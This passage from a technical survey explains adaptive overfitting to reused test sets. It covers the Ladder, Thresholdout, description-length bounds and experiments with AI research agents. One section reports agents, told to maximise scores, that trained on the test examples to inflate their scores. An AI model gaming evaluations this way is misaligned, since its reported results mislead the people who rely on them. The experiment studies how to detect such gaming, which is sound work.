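E[R[A(S, r)]]

where the average is over training sets S of a given size and random seeds r. A single training run is one draw from this distribution, and a larger test set only measures that draw more precisely.

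Suppose that changing the seed changes a model's true error with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. A developer trains one model with an old method and one with a new method, and their true errors are 6.4% and 6.0%. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points, so a lead of 0.4 points could easily be luck, even with an infinite test set. With ten runs of each method, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 0.13 points, and the same lead would be convincing.

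Those runs would still share one training set, which may happen to suit the new method. Ideally the developer would collect several training sets. Cross-validation is a substitute that needs only one dataset. In one version the developer splits the data into ten parts and trains ten times, each time leaving out a different part and testing on it. But any two of these training sets share most of their examples, so the ten scores are not independent. In 2005 Langford knew of only weak general guarantees for some kinds of cross-validation.

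The distinction matters less to someone who will use the fitted model itself. A buyer of the mushroom model needs to know that model's error, not the error of other models the developer might have trained.

### When the data do not represent the target

All these uses need test examples that represent the target population. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that a score measures performance on one data set and one learning problem, and that wider conclusions require further assumptions. Drawing the test set at random from the target population, which Nickel calls active data collection, makes it representative. Many modern data sets come from passive collection, where developers take whatever a social system has already produced, such as the ratings people chose to give or the text they chose to publish.

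In film recommendation, for example, the goal is to predict how any viewer would rate any film, but viewers rate only films they have watched, and a few popular films get most of the ratings. Suppose that k numbers describe each viewer's taste, k numbers describe each film, and a rating is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Even if we knew every film's numbers, each rating would give one equation for the viewer's k unknown numbers. With fewer than k ratings from a viewer, many possible tastes would fit the data perfectly but imply different ratings for other films. Setting aside some ratings as a test set leaves even fewer equations for estimating those numbers.

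Nickel proves a general version. A possible world is a set of preferences that fits the observed ratings and needs only k numbers per viewer and film. If the pattern of ratings is too sparse for the chosen k, and all possible worlds are equally likely, then no estimate computed from the data has any chance of being within a fixed distance of the true error. This includes estimates that reweight the data to correct for uneven sampling. Avoiding the problem requires every viewer and film to belong to a group whose members each have at least k ratings within the group.

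Few users meet this condition when tastes are complicated. With parameters matched to the Book Crossing data set of book ratings, Nickel calculates that a test can be valid for at most 58.8% of users if k = 10, 11.3% if k = 20 and 0.2% if k = 100. Collecting more data passively would help very slowly. In a typical system with ten million items, it would take at least 2·10^21 further samples on average to reach a randomly chosen item once.

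Nickel also fitted 100 different worlds with k = 50 to MovieLens 100k, a standard set of film ratings. All of them matched the observed ratings almost exactly. For a typical unobserved rating, two of these worlds differed by 23% to 49% of the rating scale, depending on the pair. The problem also affected some groups more than others. With k = 60, a test could be valid for 67% of the technicians in the data but only 14% of the homemakers.

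The theorem assumes that all possible worlds are equally likely and that ratings can be any size. Real ratings run from one to five stars, which limits how wrong an estimate can be, and someone who knows more about people's tastes could rule out many of the worlds. Nickel replies that such knowledge would be an assumption the test set cannot check. Tests also remain valid for predicting the kind of ratings people already give. The difficulty arises only when developers want to draw conclusions about all viewers and all films.

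Random sampling would help, but more theory about the model would not, because bounds on training error also assume that the examples come from the target distribution. If 10,000 randomly chosen viewers each watched and rated one randomly chosen film, Hoeffding's interval for the average error over all viewer-film pairs would be ±1.4% of the largest possible error, however many films there are. Nickel considers active data collection too expensive for the huge domains of modern AI, and many viewers would refuse to watch a film they had not chosen.

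Nickel applies the same argument to language models that answer factual questions, treating each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The target is every possible combination of the three, most of which nobody would ask about. Before drawing a random test set for such a model, a developer has to decide which questions to include and how often each should appear.

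## Guarantees from limiting feedback instead of models

A benchmark host cannot predict what people will submit, but can decide how much to tell them about their scores. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) proposes limiting this feedback as an alternative to pre-registration, where researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, which he considers too restrictive for most data analysis. An analyst who learns little about the test set cannot fit a model closely to it, so the guarantee does not require a hypothesis class.

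### Counting transcripts

A transcript is the full record of answers that the analyst has received from the test set. As in the tree argument, N possible transcripts lead to at most N possible next models, all fixed before the host draws the test set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the next model's test error is therefore within

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of its true error. This is the formula for a finite hypothesis class, with N in place of |H|. Nobody has to write down the N models or know anything about them, so a method that someone invents halfway through the project is covered too.

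With exact scores, N grows very quickly. Even if the host answers only yes or no, 1,000 answers allow 2^1,000 transcripts, and the formula gives 19 percentage points for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. N is much smaller if nearly all the answers are the same. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate procedure uses this by answering yes-or-no questions about the holdout set and stopping after a fixed number of "yes" answers. The positions of the "yes" answers determine the whole transcript, so 1,000 questions with at most five "yes" answers allow about 8 trillion transcripts. The formula then puts the next model's test error within 4.1 points of its true error.

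The analyst should therefore ask questions to which "yes" is rare and informative, such as whether a model's holdout error is more than 3 points above its training error. Questions can also be more elaborate, such as "does this learning program choose very different settings when we run it on the holdout set?" Later work with AI research agents uses a one-bit variant of this idea.

### The Ladder

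Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants mainly want to know whether they have beaten the best score so far. The host chooses a step size η and compares each submission's test error with the last published value. If the error is lower by more than η, the host publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the host repeats the old value.

Suppose the step is one percentage point and the first mushroom model has a test error of 6.2%, so the host publishes 6%. A second model has an error of 5.4%. This is not below 5%, so the host publishes 6% again, and the entrant cannot tell whether the second model was slightly better or much worse than the first. A third model has an error of 4.8%, and the host publishes 5%.

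These answers can be very inaccurate for an individual model, so Blum and Hardt measure accuracy in another way. Write rₜ for the value published after submission t. The leaderboard error over k submissions is

max over t ≤ k of | min over i ≤ t of R[fᵢ] − rₜ |

Leaderboard error is the largest difference, at any point in the competition, between the published value and the true error of the best model so far. A mechanism can keep this error small without estimating the true error of models that did not set a record, so the hardness results for adaptive queries do not apply.

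We bound the leaderboard error by counting the updates. Each update lowers the published value by at least η, and all published values lie between 0 and 1, so there are at most about 1/η updates however many models people submit. We can reconstruct the transcript from the rounds in which the value changed and the new value each time. Each update can happen in any of k rounds and take about 1/η values, so there are roughly (k/η)^(1/η) possible transcripts. Blum and Hardt's exact bound on the number of models in the tree of possible transcripts is (4k/η)^(1/η + 2).

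Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the tree has a test error within

ε = √(((1/η + 2) · ln(4k/η) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

of its true error. In that case the lowest test error so far is within ε of the lowest true error so far. The published value is within η of the lowest test error, because the host would have published any larger improvement. The leaderboard error is therefore at most ε + η.

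A larger step hides more progress, while a smaller one allows more updates and increases ε. Without constants, ε is about √(ln(k/η)/(ηn)). Setting this equal to η gives η³ ≈ ln(k/η)/n. A step below 1/n would serve no purpose, since test errors are multiples of 1/n, so we can replace ln(k/η) by ln(kn). The leaderboard error is then at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, as it does for models fixed in advance. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a step of 5 points, the explicit bound is about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 points for a million. The tree bound for exact scores was 68 points for 1,000 submissions. But a step of 5 points would hide almost every improvement on a mature benchmark, where researchers compete over fractions of a point.

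The bound also shrinks more slowly with n than the bound for models fixed in advance. The host needs eight times as many test examples to halve a cube-root bound, compared with four times as many for a square-root bound. Blum and Hardt prove that no mechanism can achieve a leaderboard error below a constant times √(log k / n), even if the analyst fixes all the models beforehand. In their example, one of k models is slightly better than random guessing and the rest guess at random. An accurate leaderboard would have to report a lower best error rate when the better model arrives, but with too few test examples nobody can tell which model it is.

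### The Ladder in practice

A host may not know in advance which step size suits a competition, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. The host finds the examples on which the new model and the record holder differ, calculates the standard deviation of the difference in their test errors, and publishes the new score only if the improvement exceeds that standard deviation. For the two models compared earlier, with 650 and 600 errors, the new one must make over about 12 fewer errors if they share 550 errors, and over about 34 fewer if their errors are unrelated. This version has no proven guarantee. Its rule resembles a significance test at the 15% level, and an adaptive analyst violates the assumptions of such a test.

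The Ladder nevertheless withstood the majority-vote attack. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to the Ladder by having the analyst combine only the random guesses that lowered the published score. After many submissions on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's score was off by no more than the score of the luckiest of k fixed guesses would be. The attack fails because only seven or eight of 1,000 random guesses would set a new record, even if the Ladder required no margin of improvement, and a vote among so few gains little.

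Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the results of a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams and 3,600 public test examples. The only changes in the top ten were a swap of sixth and eighth place in the final ranking and a reordering of fifth to seventh in the public one. Neither change was statistically significant. The competition had shown little overfitting, so the comparison tests whether the Ladder distorts a ranking little affected by overfitting, and it did not. The comparison cannot show how entrants would have behaved with less feedback, because they had developed their models using Kaggle's ordinary scores.

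A competition usually shows every team's best score. The host can run a separate Ladder for each team, but anyone with several accounts then gets several sets of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that with M accounts, the host needs on the order of M/ε³ test examples, up to logarithmic factors, to keep the error within ε. Teams that share their results have the same effect as one person with many accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank instead, a method that does not depend on who owns the accounts.

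### The reusable holdout

The Ladder is of little use to an analyst who wants to know the error of a model that did not beat the previous best, or how strongly an attribute correlates with the label. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for such questions. The analyst has full access to a training set but can reach the holdout set only through Thresholdout. Thresholdout answers statistical queries like those described earlier, except that a query may assign each example any number between 0 and 1 instead of only yes or no.

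For each query, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It calculates the query's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T plus some random noise, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and reduces a budget B by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose T is 4 percentage points. For a model with 7.0% training error and 8.1% holdout error, Thresholdout returns 7.0%. The analyst could have calculated that number without the holdout set, and learns only that the holdout error is close to the training error. The earlier mushroom model has 1.0% training error and 6.2% holdout error, a gap larger than T. Thresholdout might return 6.4% for it, which uses one unit of the budget.

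Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget B runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with n if B grows more slowly than n². The mechanism can therefore answer exponentially many queries if nearly all of them have about the same average on the training set as on the distribution.

This condition does not suit large neural networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with true labels, the small Inception network had a gap of about 14 points, so queries about models like it would use up the budget quickly. But the theorem allows any other source of estimates in place of the training average. A developer could use a separate validation set, and queries would then use up the budget only as the models began to overfit that set.

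### Why differential privacy limits overfitting

The noise in Thresholdout makes its answers differentially private. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if replacing any single example in its data set barely changes the probability of any output. With privacy parameter ρ, that probability changes by a factor of at most e^ρ.

Privacy limits overfitting because replacing one test example with a fresh draw hardly changes which model the analyst ends up with. After the replacement, the original example is new to the model, so the model's average chance of getting it wrong is its average true error. The chance of an error on that example must have been nearly the same before the replacement. Averaged over test sets and noise, the test error is therefore at least e^−ρ times the true error. With ρ = 0.05 and an average true error of 20%, the average test error is at least 19.0%.

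This argument covers only averages. Dwork and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual test sets. If the whole interaction has privacy parameter ρ, the chosen model's generalisation gap exceeds ρ in either direction with probability at most 6·exp(−ρ²n). For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.03, this probability is less than 0.1%.

The analyst's behaviour needs no restriction, because nothing calculated from private answers can be less private than the answers themselves. If the analyst can access the holdout set only through a private algorithm, every model they build is private with respect to it. A sequence of adaptive queries to private algorithms is also private, and the privacy parameters at worst add up. Earlier notions of stability in learning theory lacked this property, so a series of stable steps could produce an unstable result.

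An exact average is not private for any ρ, because replacing one example can change it with certainty. The host therefore has to add enough noise to hide single examples, but not so much that the average stops being informative, since an answer that ignores the data is perfectly private but useless. Thresholdout needs less noise because most of the privacy loss comes from only the queries that exceed the threshold.

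### An experiment with useless variables

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on a problem similar to Freedman's. They generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 attributes drawn from a standard normal distribution and a random label of +1 or −1, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

The analyst calculated each attribute's correlation with the label on the training and holdout sets. An attribute passed if the two correlations had the same sign and both were at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation of chance variation here. Of the attributes that passed, the analyst took the k with the largest training correlations and combined them in a vote, each with the sign of its correlation. About 5% of useless attributes, or roughly 500 out of 10,000, pass this check by luck, even though it uses held-out data.

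With an ordinary holdout set and k = 500, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but about 50% on fresh data. A short calculation also gives 63% for the holdout set. An attribute that passes has an average holdout correlation of about 0.015, so 500 such attributes have a combined lead of about 7.6, with a standard deviation of 22. The holdout set could no longer reveal the overfitting because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

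The analyst then repeated the procedure through Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04. For most attributes, the training and holdout correlations differed by less than that, so the analyst received the training correlation and learned almost nothing new about the holdout set. The final classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout set. The accuracy Thresholdout reported could still be up to 4 percentage points too high, because Thresholdout returns the training accuracy whenever the training and holdout accuracies differ by less than the threshold.

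In another run, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, with averages of +0.06 for one label and −0.06 for the other. Even a classifier using exactly those 20 could reach only about 61% accuracy. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection did not come from hiding every real pattern.

The theorem does not cover these runs, because Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, and Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise. The experiment is evidence that the mechanism can work under conditions the theorem does not cover, at least against this one procedure.

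### A Ladder with noise

Adding noise can also make the Ladder's error bound shrink faster as n grows. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous record and to each new published value. The leaderboard error of this Shaky Ladder is at most about n^−0.4, up to logarithmic factors, compared with n^−1/3 for the original. To halve the bound, a host needs 5.7 times as many examples instead of eight times as many.

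The original Ladder cannot match this rate even with a better proof. Hardt calls a mechanism faithful if, whenever it publishes a new value, that value is close to the submitted model's test error. The Ladder and the version that sets its own step size are both faithful. Hardt proves that no faithful mechanism has a leaderboard error that shrinks faster than n^−1/3. An attack built on this proof strongly biases the Ladder but has little effect on the Shaky Ladder.

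Improving on n^−0.4 would require progress on the general problem of adaptive queries. Hardt shows that an analyst can use an accurate leaderboard to answer any query. The analyst subtracts larger and larger constants from the query, submitting each version until one sets a new record. The published value then reveals the query's average. Each query uses up part of the range between 0 and 1, which limits how many can be answered, but a more accurate leaderboard would still give a better method for answering them.

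### Benchmarks with several criteria

The Ladder's guarantee depends on few models setting records. Many current benchmarks score language models on several tasks, and users can disagree about how much each task matters. A model that sets no record overall may be the best for a user who cares mostly about translation.

Youssef Allouah and John Duchi study this situation in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, published in September 2026. A benchmark has d criteria, and a weighting assigns each criterion a share of the total. After each submission, a user may ask for the best score so far under any weighting. Suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each model sets a record under some weighting. The first does so if only the first task counts, the second if both tasks count equally (an average error of 40% against 50%),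 and the third if only the second task counts.

Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each model beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some allowed weighting of the criteria. With one criterion and a margin of 10 points, the capacity is 11. If users may look at ten criteria but only one at a time, it is 101. If they may combine the criteria in any proportions, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

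For a fixed accuracy and a fixed probability of failure, the number of test examples needed to cover every weighting and every analyst is then proportional to

- log k, for any fixed number of criteria;
- √k, once the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k.

The constant in front of log k depends on d and can be very large. The bound for answering k arbitrary adaptive queries also grows as √k, so with enough criteria the leaderboard loses the whole advantage of tracking only the best model.

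To prove the lower bound, Allouah and Duchi take a long sequence of models that each set a record under a known weighting. They change each model's error rates slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer to an adaptive query. The change is too small to stop the model from setting its record, so the published record reveals the answer. A mechanism that kept all records accurate would therefore answer all the queries accurately, so the known limits on adaptive queries apply to it. The √k dependence remains even if the host announces only which model is approximately best.

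The Frontier Ladder gives the upper bound when there are few criteria. It keeps a new model's scores only if they improve on the earlier ones by a margin under at least one weighting of the criteria, and it adds noise to the scores it keeps. Frontier capacity limits the number of updates, as 1/η does for the original Ladder.

### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four benchmarks. They took two existing models that made different mistakes and built thousands of routers, each of which randomly assigned each prompt to one of the two models. They then combined the promising routers into a final router by majority vote, as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

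They compared two kinds of feedback, both more restrictive than an ordinary leaderboard. Scalar feedback revealed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed its score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. In the table, the gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the best published score and the best score on held-out data during the attack. Each reported gap is the 90th percentile over 250 random splits of the data. The false-winner columns give the share of trials in which the final router ranked first only on the reused data.

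| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused test items | Gap: Pareto | Gap: scalar | False winners: Pareto | False winners: scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

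The final router did not rank first on the held-out data in any trial. Pareto feedback revealed far more than scalar feedback. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed the scores of almost 13,000 random routers per trial on average, while scalar feedback revealed a total of two across all 250 trials.

The scalar gap on HELM Lite must therefore be almost entirely ordinary sampling error, which also accounts for part of the other gaps. LiveBench had only 204 reused items, and Hoeffding's interval for a single fixed model on 204 items is ±9.5 points. The difference between the gaps under the two kinds of feedback, which averages 4.2 points, is a better measure of the effect of the extra information.

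Requiring a margin reduces false winners but does not eliminate them. On HELM Capabilities, when a router had to beat every earlier submission by half a point under some weighting, Pareto feedback still produced false winners in 66.8% of trials, compared with 8.4% for scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced the number of false winners further, but eventually made the published scores less accurate because the leaderboard also withheld real improvements.

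Blum and Hardt suggested that the Ladder might explain why ordinary leaderboards often remain reliable. If researchers react only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, they use about as much information as the Ladder would give them, even when exact scores are available. Allouah and Duchi's results weaken this explanation for benchmarks with many criteria, where researchers can react to many kinds of record. However, their attacker set out to exploit the feedback, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development.

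### The cost of limited feedback

All of these mechanisms need someone to hold the test set, answer every query according to the rules and block any other access to the hidden data. The guarantee covers only information that the mechanism releases. If the host also publishes a list of the examples that most models get wrong, the transcript no longer contains everything the analyst has learned about the hidden data. What has to stay hidden depends on the mechanism. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions that publish the test inputs and withhold the labels, whereas Thresholdout requires the whole holdout set to be hidden.

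The guarantees also require a lot of data. Suppose an analyst wants 1,000 answers from Thresholdout, all within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability, and expects to exceed the threshold at most ten times. With the explicit constants that Dwork and colleagues give, the holdout set needs about 69 million examples. About 2,100 would be enough for 1,000 models fixed in advance, and collecting a fresh test set of that size for each of the 1,000 queries would take only 2.1 million. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment used 10,000 examples. But a host who sets the noise by experiment loses the proven guarantee.

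Limiting feedback also prevents developers from inspecting individual test errors to find out what their model does badly. Under the Ladder, they do not see real gains smaller than the step size until the total exceeds it. Thresholdout eventually stops answering, and the host must then collect new data.

A company that tests changes to its own system on an internal benchmark may find these drawbacks acceptable. Hardt suggests this use, and the company can hold the data itself and see all the queries. None of these mechanisms can protect public test sets such as CIFAR-10's, because their labels have already been released and can't be withdrawn. Anyone can download them and calculate exact scores in private, as often as they like.

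## Guarantees from short descriptions of the final model

Limiting feedback cannot protect a test set whose labels are already public, but a score on such a set may still be reliable if the model has a short description. Suppose an analyst has studied every label in the ImageNet test set, run thousands of experiments and arrived at a network with 60 million parameters. If someone who has never seen the test set can train an equally accurate network from a two-sentence description, then this second network depends on the test set only through those two sentences, which can contain little information about the 50,000 labels.

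Short descriptions of the final model provide the strongest reply to the case against uniform-convergence bounds for freely chosen models. The class of all models an analyst could submit is too large for a useful bound, but the class of models with short descriptions is small, even though it can include networks of any size. The analyst only has to show afterwards that the final model belongs to this smaller class, without committing to it in advance.

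### Counting descriptions

Let M be a finite set of descriptions, such as all strings of 355 bits. A decoder is a fixed procedure that turns each description m into a model f_m. It may use the training data, any amount of computing time and random seeds chosen in advance, but not the test set. The analyst must fix both M and the decoder without any information about the test set.

No f_m depends on the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to these |M| models as they do to any finite hypothesis class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f_m has a test error within

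√((ln|M| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

of its true error, even if the analyst chooses the description by reading the test labels.

Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose an analysis fails with probability at most β for every fixed input. If the analyst picks the input from |M| possibilities after seeing the same data, the analysis fails with probability at most |M|·β. The result covers any kind of failure, not only misleading error rates. Short descriptions and differential privacy protect in different ways. A one-bit output can reveal whether a particular person's record is in the data, which would violate differential privacy, and a differentially private algorithm can have very long output.

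For strings of b bits, ln|M| is about 0.69b. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a margin of 5 percentage points allows a description of about 355 bits, whereas listing the 60 million parameters would take 1.92 billion. A 2-point margin allows 52 bits, and a 1-point margin allows 9, enough to pick one model out of 512. With 10,000 test examples, a 5-point margin allows only 66 bits.

The bound also implies that badly overfitted models need long descriptions. Unless the test set is one of the unlucky 5%, no model whose score is off by more than 5 points has a 355-bit description. The obvious description of the misleading majority vote, for example, takes 1,000 bits, one for each guessing program to record whether the analyst kept or dropped it.

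### Rip van Winkle's Razor

To get a useful bound, we need a decoder that can turn a few hundred bits into a modern network. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) imagine this decoder as an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The referee knows everything that anyone knew then about machine learning, mathematics and statistics, but nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the smallest number of bits from which this referee could reproduce the model's result.

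The description does not include the trained weights. Arora and Zhang call a training method reproducible if it works for most random starting points. With such a method, the referee can train a new network that has different weights but similar accuracy. *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning* (Arora, 2021) explains that counting the bits in the training program would not work, because the program calls software libraries written after the test set appeared, and their code would have to count too.

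The referee for ImageNet understands "Train with momentum 0.9" because momentum is older than the test set, but would not understand "Use batch normalization", which is newer. Researchers may have adopted batch normalization because it raised scores on popular test sets, so the description has to define it in terms of older operations. Arora and Zhang write the definition as a graph of 12 nodes and 12 connections. The connections take 60 bits and the meanings of the nodes take 33, for a total of about 100 bits.

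Their theorem gives a tighter bound than the simple formula when the error rate is low. It also divides δ equally among all description lengths up to a maximum C, so nobody has to fix the length in advance. With C = 5,000, this costs about 12 extra bits. For a model with a b-bit description, the true error exceeds the test error by at most

√(2 · ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (b + log₂(C/δ)) / n)

where p is the resulting upper bound on the true error, so we have to solve an equation to find it. For a 426-bit description of the network ResNet-152, the margin is 2.9 points, compared with 5.5 from the simple formula.

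The table gives Arora and Zhang's results for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264, two deep image classifiers developed after 2012. A prediction counts as an error if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses. The bounds are upper limits on the true error with 95% confidence, for n = 50,000.

| Network | Test error | Cost of English text | Bits if referee knows AlexNet | Bound | Bits if not | Bound |
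|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 1 bit per character | 426 | 7.39% | 729 | 8.49% |
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 10 bits per word | 556 | 7.89% | 1,032 | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 1 bit per character | 362 | 8.08% | 741 | 9.55% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 10 bits per word | 454 | 8.47% | 980 | 10.35% |

These bounds rule out severe overfitting, although they allow the true error to be 1.5 to 2.1 times the test error. We cannot use them to determine which network is better, because the two test errors differ by only 0.8 points.

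### Judgement calls in the count

The bit count depends heavily on whether the referee knows AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition, because later networks inherited its data augmentation and its training and testing procedures. At one bit per character, a referee who does not know AlexNet needs 303 more bits for ResNet-152 and 379 more for DenseNet-264. Arora and Zhang argue that the referee should be allowed to know it, because AlexNet's designers developed it on ImageNet's 2010 data and their paper was due before the 2012 contest began.

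The number of bits to count for English text is also debatable. One bit per character is about the compression rate a good language model achieves on Wikipedia articles. The alternative, 10 bits per word, assumes a vocabulary of at most 875 words, the number in a controlled form of English for aircraft maintenance manuals. Arora and Zhang suggest that a similar vocabulary would be enough for deep learning, but they list only part of one.

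Arora and Zhang compiled the referee's technical vocabulary in 2021, when they knew which operations successful networks use. It has ten types of layer, so naming one takes 4 bits. If a vocabulary from 2012 had contained 1,000 types, each name would take 10 bits, adding 30 bits in total for the five basic layers in ResNet-152's main chain. That is a small increase, but hindsight could shorten other parts of the description too. The vocabulary also includes AdaDelta, a training method published in December 2012, after the contest. They justify including it on the grounds that the original AdaDelta paper contained no ImageNet experiments.

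Different choices can change the total considerably. Arora described ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, in 190 words and counted about 2,500 bits, more than twice the highest count in the table.

Arora and Zhang do not report trying to train a network from their descriptions. The initial width setting for ResNet-152 is 32 in their main text but 64 in their appendix, a discrepancy that a trial run would probably have exposed.

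### Recipes passed between AI agents

People cannot forget what they know about a test set, but a new instance of a language model starts with only its training and its prompt. In June 2026, Martin Bertran, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu used this difference to test the compression idea. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, an explorer agent repeatedly edits a training script, trains a model and sees the model's score on a test set. A compressor agent then reads the record of the search and the best script, and writes a recipe of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A reproducer agent follows the recipe using the training data, but has no access to the test set, the explorer's code or the record of the search. All three agents are instances of Claude Opus, Anthropic's language model. The experimenters also kept a check set that no agent could use.

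Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, the compressor wrote a recipe for that model and a reproducer tried it. The last column of the table shows how many of these attempts succeeded with 32-token recipes. An attempt succeeded if the reproducer's model scored better than the explorer's or within 5% of it in relative terms.

| Data set | Task | Test examples | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
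| Gene-Expr | classify synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Folktables | predict income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | classify the sentiment of sentences | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| HH-RLHF | predict which answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | remove noise from images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet | classify images | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
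| CIFAR-10 | classify images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |

Overall, 38 of 41 attempts succeeded, and the same number succeeded with 64 tokens. The 5% tolerance is loose for accurate models. If the explorer's model is 94% accurate, a reproduction with about 89% accuracy passes, although it makes nearly twice as many errors.

The recipes did carry information. On six data sets, reproducers given an empty recipe performed only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. For one language model with about 30 non-default settings, performance held up with a 16-token recipe but dropped sharply with 8 tokens, which left no room for the batch size and two other settings.

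The explorers showed no overfitting in these runs, as their scores on the test set and the check set stayed close. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (*AIRA2*, 2026) similarly hid the labels from research agents and evaluated every model on the same split. They concluded that the overfitting reported in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, not memorised data.

The formal guarantee for a 32-token recipe is weak because it must cover every possible string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound is about 6 points for 50,000 test examples and 19 points for 5,000. Bertran, Roth and Wu therefore treat the number of tokens as a rough measure of description length. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, so giving plausible recipes more weight could tighten the bound.

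*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used such a weighting for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It weighted each prompt by its probability under a language model and calculated a bound from the training error. For handwritten ImageNet prompts, the bound on the true error was 31.9%, compared with 44.8% when all prompts had equal weight. The test error was 25.6%. Nobody has yet constructed a suitable weighting for recipes written by research agents.

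### One-bit feedback

Bertran, Roth and Wu also ran a version that gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. After each submission, the explorer learns only whether the model beat the best score so far, whereas the original Ladder would show it a rounded score.

The explorer may submit up to 50 models and must stop after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the jth improvement can come after at most C(49, j − 1) transcripts, the number of ways to choose j − 1 of the other 49 submissions. This bound is 1 for the first improvement and about 14 million for the seventh.

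Putting these counts into the earlier formula for transcripts, with n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05 divided equally among the seven improvements, gives an interval of ±2.4 points for the first improvement and ±4.7 for the seventh. All seven intervals hold simultaneously with 95% probability. The experimenters have to set both limits before the run, because choosing them to suit the transcript would invalidate the bound.

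For the five classification tasks, a tighter calculation based on the binomial distribution gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the seventh improvement had a test accuracy of 93.9%, and its true accuracy is between 91.4% and 95.9% if the assumptions hold. Some later models had intervals entirely above those of earlier ones, so under the same assumptions they were more accurate. Scores on the test set and the check set differed by at most 1.9 points.

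On all eight data sets, the explorer's results on the check set with less feedback were as good as with full scores or slightly better. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar method to self-improving agents. Its method reveals only the decision about each proposed change and divides the permitted failure probability among all possible histories of decisions.

### Agents told to overfit

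If a high score comes from peculiarities of the test set, a short recipe should fail to reproduce it. To test this prediction, Bertran, Roth and Wu gave explorers the test examples and labels and told them to maximise the score by any means. For some tasks they also made overfitting easier, for instance by cutting CIFAR-10's test set to 200 images and making 10% of the labels wrong. The explorers soon found that they could train on the test examples.

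Of 102 models that set a new best score, the experimenters counted 38 as overfitted because they did more than 10% better, in relative terms, on the test set than on the check set. They then gave reproducers recipes of up to 128 tokens and counted a reproduction as failed if the explorer's score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. Reproduction failed for all 38 overfitted models and for 6 of the other 64, so the method detected overfitting with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

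This was an easy case for the detector. The explorers gained their advantage by training on test examples, which the reproducers did not have, and the reproducers had instructions to ignore any advice to use such data. The result does not show that the method would detect a gain of one or two points from years of choosing models by their scores, and a gain that small would be within the 5% tolerance anyway. The 100% sensitivity is also uncertain. If the 38 models were independent, a true sensitivity of 92% could still produce a perfect result about 4% of the time, and models from the same run are not independent.

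For a 128-token description and 5,000 test examples, the theorem's bound is about 37 percentage points. This is too loose to give much support, so the detector relies on the observed failures to reproduce.

### The reproduced model and the original

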